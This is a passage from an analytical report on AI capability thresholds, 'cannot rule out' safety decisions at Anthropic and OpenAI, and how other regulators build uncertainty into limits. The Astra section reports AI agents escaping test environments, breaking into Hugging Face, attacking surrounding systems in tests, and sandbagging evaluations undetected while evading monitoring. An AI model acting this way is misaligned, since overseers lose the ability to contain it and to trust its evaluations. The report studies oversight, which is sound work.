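The researchers chose most of these values themselves to illustrate the method, rather than asking a panel of experts. They clearly separate the inputs based on outside evidence from their own guesses.

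| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide cybercrime damage a year | $500 billion; 90% range $100 billion to $1 trillion | Two victim surveys and security spending, with a review of 27 earlier estimates |
| Division of the damage between ten kinds of attack | For example, $100 billion for ransomware against large companies | Guess, fitted to the total |
| Additional attacks because of AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the kind | Guess |
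| Success rate of additional attacks on large companies | 60% | Six successes in ten runs on a test network |
| Exposure if only approved customers have access | 0.1% to 9% of public access | Guess |

Only the first input has a range. Carrying that range through the calculation gives $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion of additional harm a year, but this treats every other input as exact. Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion figure from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough reference.

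Even this claim depends on the guesses, because the total would fall to about $1 billion if worldwide damage were at the low end and AI increased the number of attacks by about 1% instead of 2–20%. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. The total stays well above $1 billion when Anterola and colleagues assume that defences stop some of the additional attacks, but AI could also help stop attacks that would have happened anyway. A 14% reduction in existing cybercrime would offset the whole $67.9 billion.

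The success rate is also uncertain. The 60% comes from a test on a simulated company network, but multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps of an attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much. Anterola and colleagues publish both figures and call the discrepancy an open question. It may arise partly because the step probabilities come from the study of ransomware against smaller businesses, while the test involves taking over a corporate network. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion, so this sevenfold disagreement affects the total less than the guess about how many attacks AI adds.

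Their proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed all 32 steps of an attack on the test network using at most 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both had already crossed the threshold when the proposal appeared in July 2026. Fixing the token limit is sensible because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens.

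The proposal's decision rule is meant to stop one lucky run from determining the result, but it does not. A model crosses the threshold when the lower confidence bound on its success rate is above zero, and with the exact method that Anterola and colleagues use, one success is always enough. One success in ten runs gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Requiring the lower bound to exceed 5% would solve this problem. With ten runs, a model would then need at least three successes, so GPT-5.5 would not have crossed the threshold, but Mythos Preview would have.

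The estimate of harm is also inconsistent with the capability threshold. For a model that never completes the attack, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion a year, mostly from phishing, fraud and simple malware. A risk threshold of $1 billion would therefore have led to a much lower capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues justify their capability threshold by the observed change from no completed attacks to some. This is a reasonable place to begin closer scrutiny, but they did not derive the threshold from an acceptable level of harm, the method Koessler and colleagues recommend.

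### Harms without a track record

Anterola and colleagues give no estimate of expected harm from biological weapons. There are records of how often people attempt cyberattacks, how often the attacks succeed and how much damage they do, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for comparable records to exist. Experts can give probability estimates for each stage, but "nothing can validate them against attacks that have never happened".

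The structure of the risk model is uncertain too. If an attacker can complete a stage by two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance of completing the stage is 51%. A model that includes only one route would give 30%. Experts disagree about how many real routes there are, and a wider range around each probability doesn't correct for a missing route.

They do outline a rule that might work once experts have made the estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of its simulated effect on an attacker's success rate were above a set ratio, such as 2. This is an upper-bound rule, since a model would cross the threshold whenever the probability that its effect exceeds the ratio is more than 10%. For comparison, the Bayesian analysis of the eight-week laboratory trial had a best estimate of 1.42 for a typical task, but its 90th percentile was about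 2.1, which is above 2. The trial didn't measure attack success, so this doesn't mean that the models it tested would have crossed the threshold.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the rate of progress rather than an estimate of harm. The threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. Using a combined index of benchmark scores, they calculate that Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's earlier models at 2.66 times the normal rate, so it didn't cross the threshold.

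They take the factor of five from OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement and read its "several months" as three. On that reading, a company that just meets the threshold would be one year of normal progress ahead of the trend, as it would be after a year at Anthropic's doubled rate. But the two conditions aren't equivalent at other speeds. After a year at 2.66 times the normal rate, the company would be 1.66 years ahead and still wouldn't cross the fivefold threshold. A minimum meant to cover all the companies' thresholds would then miss an acceleration well beyond the doubling in Anthropic's policy.

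### When the worst case dominates

Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a more basic objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, but speak only for themselves. Engineers who build a bridge know that even the worst failure won't kill a billion people. According to Collman and colleagues, AI developers have no such assurance, because the worst possible harm is human extinction.

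Extinction sets an upper bound on harm, but that bound doesn't help to calculate expected harm. With about 8 billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of one in a million corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a risk of one in a thousand to 8 million. The result depends almost entirely on a probability for which there is no track record. Better data on phishing or laboratory skills would hardly change the result.

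Collman and colleagues also argue that the companies' policies imply more knowledge than the companies have. The policies set thresholds for dangers that someone has thought of, which implies that everything else is safe enough to ignore. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand it well enough, but also called for a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that understanding a risk poorly doesn't make it small. They also criticise companies for treating a test that finds no dangerous ability as proof that the model has none, since a capable model might hide what it can do.

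Some of this criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 policy, and OpenAI now treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the main companies still don't publish a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, or an estimate of the risk from dangers they haven't thought of.

The best reply to the objection is that people can criticise and correct an explicit estimate even if it is poor. Collman and colleagues largely agree. They ask companies to publish their estimate of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are, the chance that a test misses something and how much risk they will accept. A statement such as "5% from causes we have not anticipated" would meet their request, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from one of 0.2%. Rogero is also a co-author of the paper on probabilistic risk assessment.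 Collman and colleagues object to confidence without numbers, although they expect that honest numbers would show the risk to be unacceptable.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* illustrates how publishing rough estimates helps. Because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, readers can see the sevenfold discrepancy and work out which guesses matter most. Readers can't do this with a policy that refers only to "significant" risk. The case for publishing estimates is weaker if the company that makes them also benefits from low ones. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk model, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance.

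Criticising an estimate is also easier than correcting it. Reviewers can do both for common cybercrime, because surveys and incident reports will show whether damage is rising roughly as predicted. A risk threshold with a stated percentile could be practical for such crime within a few years. For biological attacks, reviewers can check the reasoning and the evidence for individual steps, but can't compare the final probability with a record of past attacks. Such estimates are more useful for finding the stage that most needs a safeguard than for showing that a model is below a limit. An estimate of extinction risk couldn't be corrected after the event, because there would be no survivors.

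The objection is therefore strongest against very low estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a company calculates that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that its analysis has missed an important danger, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the company's estimate. By contrast, if the company's estimate were 5%, the risk would still be one in 200 even if that figure were ten times too high, so a regulator could reasonably act on it without waiting for a better estimate.

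## What companies did when a model came near a threshold

Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to three models because they could not rule out that each had crossed a threshold, though they had not found that any of them had. In a fourth case, Anthropic concluded that a model was below the threshold for automated AI research, partly by asking its own staff.

| Case | Threshold in doubt | Company's conclusion | Action | What became of the doubt |
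|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Helping people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | Not ruled out | Release with stronger safeguards | Evidence on biology still ambiguous in February 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Helping novices create known biological threats | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Release with stronger safeguards | Same wording again for GPT-5 |
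| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Doing all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Below the threshold | No further safeguards | Anthropic replaced the threshold in February 2026 |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber capability | Not ruled out | Pause in some work, stricter controls | OpenAI found on September 1 that the model met it |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time paired its capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are increasingly strict sets of safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that reached this threshold or that it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it.

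Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on that test. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a companion model, improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

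Anthropic also ran a small trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to a summary in *Claude 4*, the internet group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times the internet group's, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. For Sonnet 4 the ratio was 1.70.

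A company that compared only best estimates with limits would have cleared Opus 4. But if the 13 points are the half-width of a 95% range, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, and the probability that it was above 2.8 is about 36%. If the 13 points are a standard error, that probability is about 43%. For Sonnet 4, it is about 5% on the 95% reading, assuming its group's score was equally uncertain. Anthropic had other evidence and did not decide on these figures alone, but they give a rough idea of what "cannot rule out" meant in practice. A chance of about one in three seems to have been too high to rule out, while a chance of one in twenty seems to have been low enough.

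Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Kaplan gave the same reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He was concerned that a novice terrorist could use the model to make a far more destructive weapon.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are AI models that check a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only content about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, so that copying a file as large as Opus 4 would take long enough that somebody might notice.

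Anthropic had decided to prepare these safeguards after releasing Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. Caution therefore required fairly little sacrifice, since the company could still release Opus 4 on schedule. The case shows that Anthropic would accept some extra computing cost and some wrongly blocked users when it was unsure whether a model needed the safeguards, but not that it would have delayed a release for the same reason.

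Outsiders could read Anthropic's reasoning but had trouble reconstructing its decision. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Because the ASL-3 status was provisional, it was also unclear which of Anthropic's other promises applied. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, because it was only treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3. If a rule for doubtful cases lets doubt trigger a threshold's safeguards, doubt should also trigger the other duties tied to that threshold.

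Anthropic still had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and some of its evidence was weak. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 (±0.08) and Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41 (±0.1). Anthropic counted the similar scores as only weak evidence that the new model was no more dangerous, because gradual changes can hide the crossing of a threshold, which it called a "frog-boiling effect". The firm that wrote the questions expected human experts to score about 0.1, so both models may already have been far above them. When testers took the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, which was reasonable because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

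### ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI acted two months later, it gave gradual change as its main reason. ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, was only slightly better at biology than OpenAI's earlier models, which were already close to the High threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* argues that such steps may each look minor but together carry a model over the threshold. Suppose each new model is 10% more capable than the last and the tests can detect only differences above 15%. Testers who compared each model with its predecessor would never find a change, but the seventh successor would be almost twice as capable as the original.

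Most of the results were close to those of o3, OpenAI's model from April 2025. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, although all of the models beat the human average of 40%. It was the best OpenAI model at fixing errors in laboratory protocols but stayed below the median expert. The clearest gain was in searching the scientific literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depended on such searches and that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. The 95% range for four out of ten is 17% to 69%.

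Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields a great deal. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that some of the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns novices, and the evidence was weakest for them.

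OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met the threshold, but rated it High as a precaution. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

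After the rating, the argument for the model's safety depended on its safeguards, which have measurement errors of their own. One AI system picked out conversations about biology, and another judged whether an answer was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second system caught 84% of the answers it should have caught. OpenAI's analysis assumes that an attacker needs many answers over weeks or months. If that is right and each attempt risks a ban, missing about one in six is less serious than it sounds, but it would be much worse if one jailbreak worked every time.

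*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, agrees that the model might have been dangerous but says it is very unclear how OpenAI infers risk from test results. It also says that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI had never explained why o3 fell short of the threshold. This criticism is strong because if OpenAI could not clear ChatGPT agent, it is hard to see how it had cleared o3, which had nearly the same scores, three months earlier. The analysis also says the required standard of security is so vague that outsiders couldn't disprove a claim to have met it.

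### Tests and a staff survey on automated research

Anthropic had a threshold for automated AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The company would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of models pursuing unintended goals to acceptable levels. An earlier checkpoint covered models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no "bright line" where such abilities become concerning.

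Anthropic compared its best estimates with numerical limits set for the checkpoint's tests. One task was to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, with a limit of 20% successful attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (a range of 21% to 47%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (15% to 46%). Anthropic recorded both as above the limit and stopped using the test to rule the ability out. On 42 harder software problems, the limit was 50% and Opus 4 averaged 40%. Anthropic recorded the model as below the limit, although the range for similar problems could be as wide as 26% to 55%.

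The choice between average and best runs also mattered. One of the research tests asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model, and the limit was an expert's fourfold improvement. The best runs of both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 passed this limit, but Anthropic's rule used the average, and Opus 4's was only about 3.0. An average is a suitable measure of whether a model can replace an employee, who has to be reliable, but the best run may be more informative when the concern is a thief or saboteur who can keep trying.

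Anthropic combined these results with an internal survey. Researchers reported some productivity gains, but all agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. Unanimous agreement is stronger evidence when more people respond. With ten respondents, up to about 28% of similar colleagues might disagree, and with a hundred, up to about 4%. More respondents would not help if they all overlooked the same thing, or if they all knew that a "yes" would create work for their employer.

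The survey was still sensible, because people who use a model every day notice failures that short tasks would never reveal, and no benchmark reproduces a researcher's job. But a yes-or-no question gives little warning. If each respondent had estimated the probability that the model could do the job, a rise from 2% to 20% between two models would have shown that models were getting close to the threshold, even though everyone might still have answered "no".

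Anthropic admitted that by February 2026 ruling out this threshold had become more subjective. Its new policy that month dropped the threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic kept a single, higher threshold based on the pace of AI progress, and that it no longer promises the affirmative case that the lower one required. Anthropic removed the lower threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it, though the higher one may be a better guide to danger.

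### Astra

OpenAI had less time to prepare for Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the release delay.

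For a Critical model, the policy required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the policy, in April 2025, that it expected to update it again before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. In August 2026, the company wrote stricter controls and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them, while other work continued. Whether this complied with the policy depends on whether those controls count as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI treated them as if they did, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

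A separate security incident makes it hard to tell how much the threshold itself slowed OpenAI. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the preceding three weeks, the company's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times and had once broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in, including some of Astra's. On August 18, OpenAI reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads remained paused. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

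On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

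This is much firmer evidence than anyone had for the biological cases. A tester can let a model attack a computer in a laboratory and see whether the attack works, but no responsible tester would let a novice complete a biological weapon. The main gap in the published account is evidence for the word "many" in the threshold. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, and outsiders had to trust its judgement that these represented many critical systems. Maintainers of the affected software can at least confirm the new flaws once OpenAI reports them.

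The firmer finding did not lead to another pause. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before announcing it, and released Astra on September 3. By then it considered the safeguards sufficient. Most of the delay therefore came while the company was still unsure. If it had waited for proof, the model's developers would have worked for up to 25 more days without some of the stricter controls.

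The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The card also reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. If later models share this ability, a low score will be weaker evidence that they are below a threshold.

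### What the "cannot rule out" standard achieved

The standard led both companies to add protections before they had proof of danger, and in Astra's case it arrived within a month. The standard also gave them a reason to build safeguards early. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers and found that ASL-3 was feasible at reasonable cost. If both companies had waited for definitive evidence about biology, several more capable models might have gone on sale before they had it.

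Neither company gave a confidence level, so the Opus 4 trial is the best public clue to how strict the standard was. It suggests that a chance of about one in three was enough for ASL-3, but it doesn't show whether 10% would have been. The right figure surely depends on the safeguard, because a classifier that uses a little computing power makes sense at a much lower probability than a halt in development. If a company uses the same phrase for both safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether it required more evidence for the more disruptive one.

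The standard also becomes less informative with each new model. OpenAI repeated the precautionary biological rating in *GPT-5*, along with the statement that it had no definitive evidence. This was consistent, because if OpenAI could not clear one model, it would have difficulty clearing another that was at least as capable. But suppose the probability of being over the threshold is 20% for one model, 60% for the next and 95% for a third. All three would get the same safeguards and the same announcement, although the danger would have grown a great deal. Publishing even a rough estimate of that probability would show the difference.

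At that point the lower threshold no longer distinguishes between new models, and the important decisions concern the next threshold up. The company must again rule out a crossing, usually with less developed tests and much more to lose. According to GovAI, Anthropic itself argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached the higher levels, since that could require very costly safeguards or a pause. Companies can therefore apply the standard honestly most easily when the safeguards are ready and cheap.

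OpenAI applies a stricter version of the same idea in its monitoring of Astra. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The capability thresholds have no such deadline or default action. Anthropic called its ASL-3 decision provisional in May 2025, but it set no date for deciding whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards.

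### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would guide its own staff and also help persuade governments and competitors to act, once it could show them evidence that a model had crossed one. In February 2026, it conceded that the effort to persuade others had mostly failed. Capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and Anthropic could not tell whether some models that had clearly approached a threshold had passed it.

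In biology, Anthropic's models fell into a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed the quick tests but were not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic could add safeguards anyway, but this ambiguity was a poor basis for asking others to do the same. A government that hears "we cannot rule it out" about one model after another has little reason to think the latest one is different. Anthropic might have made a stronger case with a probability, such as "We think it is 70% likely that this model is over the threshold", which a sceptical official could question and compare with last year's figure.

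Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that a company could hardly meet alone. As an example of such a requirement, it cited security against the most capable state attackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible and likely to need help from intelligence agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

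Besides dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic moved protection against theft by states into its recommendations for the industry. In exchange, it promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, grade itself on them, and release a risk report every three to six months. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's commentary, reacted rather negatively at first but became more favourable after studying the details. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have let less careful developers take the lead. It could have kept the promise but used an exception, hidden in a footnote, for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. That would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the promise and explain why.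 Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave commitments in place that it won't follow.

Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic let many people believe the commitment was binding and did not correct them. The ASL-3 report of May 2025 is good evidence for the critics. It described the policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, nine months before Anthropic withdrew the commitment. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get the same reaction as a pause if Anthropic released the model anyway.

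Anthropic would probably have broken its promise, and admitting this is better than pretending otherwise. But the promise was meant to bind the company when keeping it became hard, and honesty doesn't restore that. Ambiguous tests don't justify the change by themselves either, since a company can pause when it is in doubt, as OpenAI partly did six months later. The stronger argument is that it is difficult for one company to act alone. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic believes this, it should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

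### How much a reassuring risk report proves

The new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, so outside reviews matter more than they did. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct. However, it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities will provide less assurance as the models improve.

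A report of low risk should reassure people only to the extent that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% probability that the risk is higher than Anthropic says, and expects the methods to give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods would also give a reassuring result 70% of the time when the risk is higher, a reassuring report should lower the outsider's probability only to about 16%. If they would do so only 10% of the time, the same report should lower it to under 3%.

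## How other regulated fields write uncertainty into their limits

The AI companies that applied the "cannot rule out" standard never specified how sure they had to be. Regulators of sport, medicines, chemicals and fishing face similar uncertainty, but most write a confidence level or a fixed allowance into their rules. Those rules differ in who loses out when the evidence can't show which side of a limit something is on.

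| Scheme | How the rule treats uncertainty | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Doping tests | The result must exceed the threshold plus a guard band | The anti-doping authority |
| EU road tests of cars | Measured emissions may exceed the limit by a fixed factor | People who breathe the exhaust |
| Generic drugs | The whole 90% range must lie between 80% and 125% of the original | The manufacturer |
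| Toxic substances | The safe dose starts from a lower confidence bound | Makers and users of the substance |
| US marine mammal deaths | The limit uses a low estimate of the population | The fishing industry |
| Changes to US nuclear plants | Mean risk is compared with a guideline, with more scrutiny near the boundary | The plant's owner |

### How to calculate a guard band

In a speed enforcement example from OIML, the limit is 100 km/h, the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. On a bell curve, that requires a reading 3.09 standard uncertainties above the limit. The police therefore issue tickets only for readings above 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h.

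A driver whose true speed is 103 km/h has only about a 3% chance of getting a ticket, while one driving at 110 km/h has about a 91% chance. The police accept missing many slight offenders in order to avoid punishing innocent drivers. A radar with half the uncertainty would let the police lower the reading that triggers a ticket to just over 103 km/h without accusing more innocent drivers.

Manufacturing often uses the opposite guard band. Under an ISO standard for checking parts, the default working limit is two standard uncertainties inside the permitted range. Even a part that measures exactly at the working limit then has only a 2.3% chance of being outside the permitted range, but the manufacturer has to throw away some good parts.

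A laboratory may also be unsure how large its measurement error is. OIML gives the example of nandrolone, a steroid that occurs naturally in some livestock but that farmers may not use to make animals grow faster. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory measured ten prepared samples and found a standard deviation of 0.20. If it had known the standard deviation exactly, a 95% guard band would have been 1.645 × 0.20, or 0.33. Because ten samples give only a rough estimate, the guide uses a multiplier of 1.83, which raises the guard band to 0.37 and the working limit to 2.37. A result above the working limit leads to a confirmatory test.

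Some rules limit the measurement uncertainty instead of adding a guard band. For example, a grocery scale might have to be accurate to within 0.5 grams when weighing a kilogram. Under one rule from legal metrology, the inspector may compare the best estimate of the scale's error directly with that limit, but only if the estimate is accurate to within a third of the limit, or about 0.17 grams. A less accurate inspection doesn't count, even if its result is favourable.

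### Salbutamol

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) builds a guard band into its published limit for salbutamol, an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses. At higher doses, or when swallowed, it can act as a stimulant or help build muscle. The threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, but a laboratory reports a violation only above a "decision limit" of 1,200.

The calculation appears in WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian edition of its technical document on decision limits. The largest standard uncertainty that WADA accepts for salbutamol is 100 ng/mL, or 10% of the 1,000 ng/mL threshold. WADA multiplies this by 1.645, for one-sided 95% confidence, and adds the resulting guard band of 164.5 ng/mL to the threshold to get 1,164.5 ng/mL. It then rounds up to two significant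 figures, which gives 1,200 ng/mL and raises the confidence to almost 98%.

WADA sets the decision limit using the largest uncertainty it accepts, not the uncertainty of the laboratory that tested the sample. All athletes therefore face the same limit, and a laboratory can't move it by measuring more or less carefully. A more accurate laboratory is still better at separating athletes on either side of the decision limit, although it catches fewer of those who are only slightly above the threshold. If an athlete's true concentration is 1,100, a laboratory with 10% uncertainty has about an 18% chance of reporting a violation, and one with 5% uncertainty has about a 3% chance. At a true concentration of 1,300, the chances are about 78% and 94%.

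The technical document requires the laboratory to average three measurements and cut off the result after three significant figures instead of rounding it. In one worked example, a cannabis test gives 216.7 against a limit of 216 after adjustment for the concentration of the urine. The laboratory reports 216, which does not exceed the limit, so the athlete passes.

A result slightly above the decision limit stands even if the laboratory's uncertainty range extends below that limit, because the guard band already allows for measurement error. A result between the threshold and the decision limit is negative, whatever uncertainty the laboratory states, but the laboratory recommends that the authorities consider the result when they plan future tests. This is a sensible use of an uncertain result, since it leads to more testing without accusing anybody.

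*The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances in the world anti-doping program* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) traces these limits back to 2010. Before then, laboratories had to consider measurement uncertainty but had no published decision limit. For more than 30 other substances, WADA sets a minimum reporting level, and its code bars athletes from challenging the level or arguing that the laboratory's estimate might be wrong. This prevents a good deal of litigation, but it also means that athletes can't correct a badly chosen level by appealing. Duffy and colleagues want WADA to review every prohibited substance and update its limits at least once a year.

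### What the guard band did not cover

In September 2017, a urine sample from the British cyclist Chris Froome at the Vuelta a España contained 1,428 ng/mL of salbutamol, adjusted for the concentration of his urine. With a 10% measurement uncertainty, the chance that the true figure was below the 1,000 ng/mL limit is about 0.1%, yet the authorities cleared him the following July.

They could do so because the threshold limits the dose only indirectly. At the time, athletes could inhale up to 1,600 micrograms in 24 hours, with no more than 800 in any 12. People excrete the drug at different rates, and one person's rate can change from day to day. *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma* cites a modelling study in which athletes who followed the dosing rules could still test positive. The guard band allows for error in measuring the drug's concentration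 in urine, but not for error in inferring the dose from that concentration.

WADA's rules deal with this second error by letting athletes explain the result. An athlete can take a known dose under supervision to show that it produces an unusually high concentration. The investigators accepted that such a study could not reproduce Froome's condition, because he had been ill, dehydrated and halfway through a race, and had increased his dose shortly before the test (WADA, 2018). According to the *Q&A response to public comments on the proceedings involving Mr. Froome* from UCI, cycling's governing body, he instead used the 21 samples he had given during the race. They showed that his excretion varied a great deal even at low, steady doses.

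Froome's case was not exceptional. WADA reports that of 41 completed cases from 2013 to 2017 in which salbutamol was the only substance, 21 led to suspensions and 8 to acquittals. The rest included reprimands and cases where the athlete had a medical exemption. The acquittal rate of about 20% is much higher than the guard band's 5% error rate would suggest. The two rates measure different things, but the gap suggests that variation between people mattered more than laboratory error.

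The explanation stage was less predictable than the laboratory stage. It took almost ten months, and UCI relied partly on WADA's access to unpublished studies that neither UCI nor Froome had seen. UCI also acknowledged that the Italian cyclist Alessandro Petacchi's earlier case might have gone differently under the newer rules, which adjust for concentrated urine. The threshold is still 1,000 ng/mL in the 2026 rules quoted in German Sport University Cologne's *S3 beta 2 agonists*, although athletes may now inhale no more than 600 micrograms in any 8 hours.

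The EU's compute threshold is similar in that its 30% margin covers error in the compute estimate but not uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous. In both systems, a more precise measurement would not resolve the second kind of uncertainty.

### An allowance that manufacturers can aim for

Since 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as one in the laboratory. The road test uses portable instruments, which are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the European Commission multiplied the legal limit for nitrogen oxides by a "conformity factor" greater than one. A car passes the road test if its measured emissions are below this higher limit.

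Like the speed trap, this rule favours whoever is being tested when the measurement is uncertain. But a manufacturer knows the conformity factor before it designs the car, so it can design to the higher limit. The limit for diesel cars under the Euro 6 standard is 80 milligrams per kilometre. A conformity factor of 1.5 would raise the working limit to 120. If the portable instruments had a standard uncertainty of 15%, a manufacturer that wanted a 95% chance of passing could sell a car that really emitted about 96 milligrams, 20% over the legal limit.

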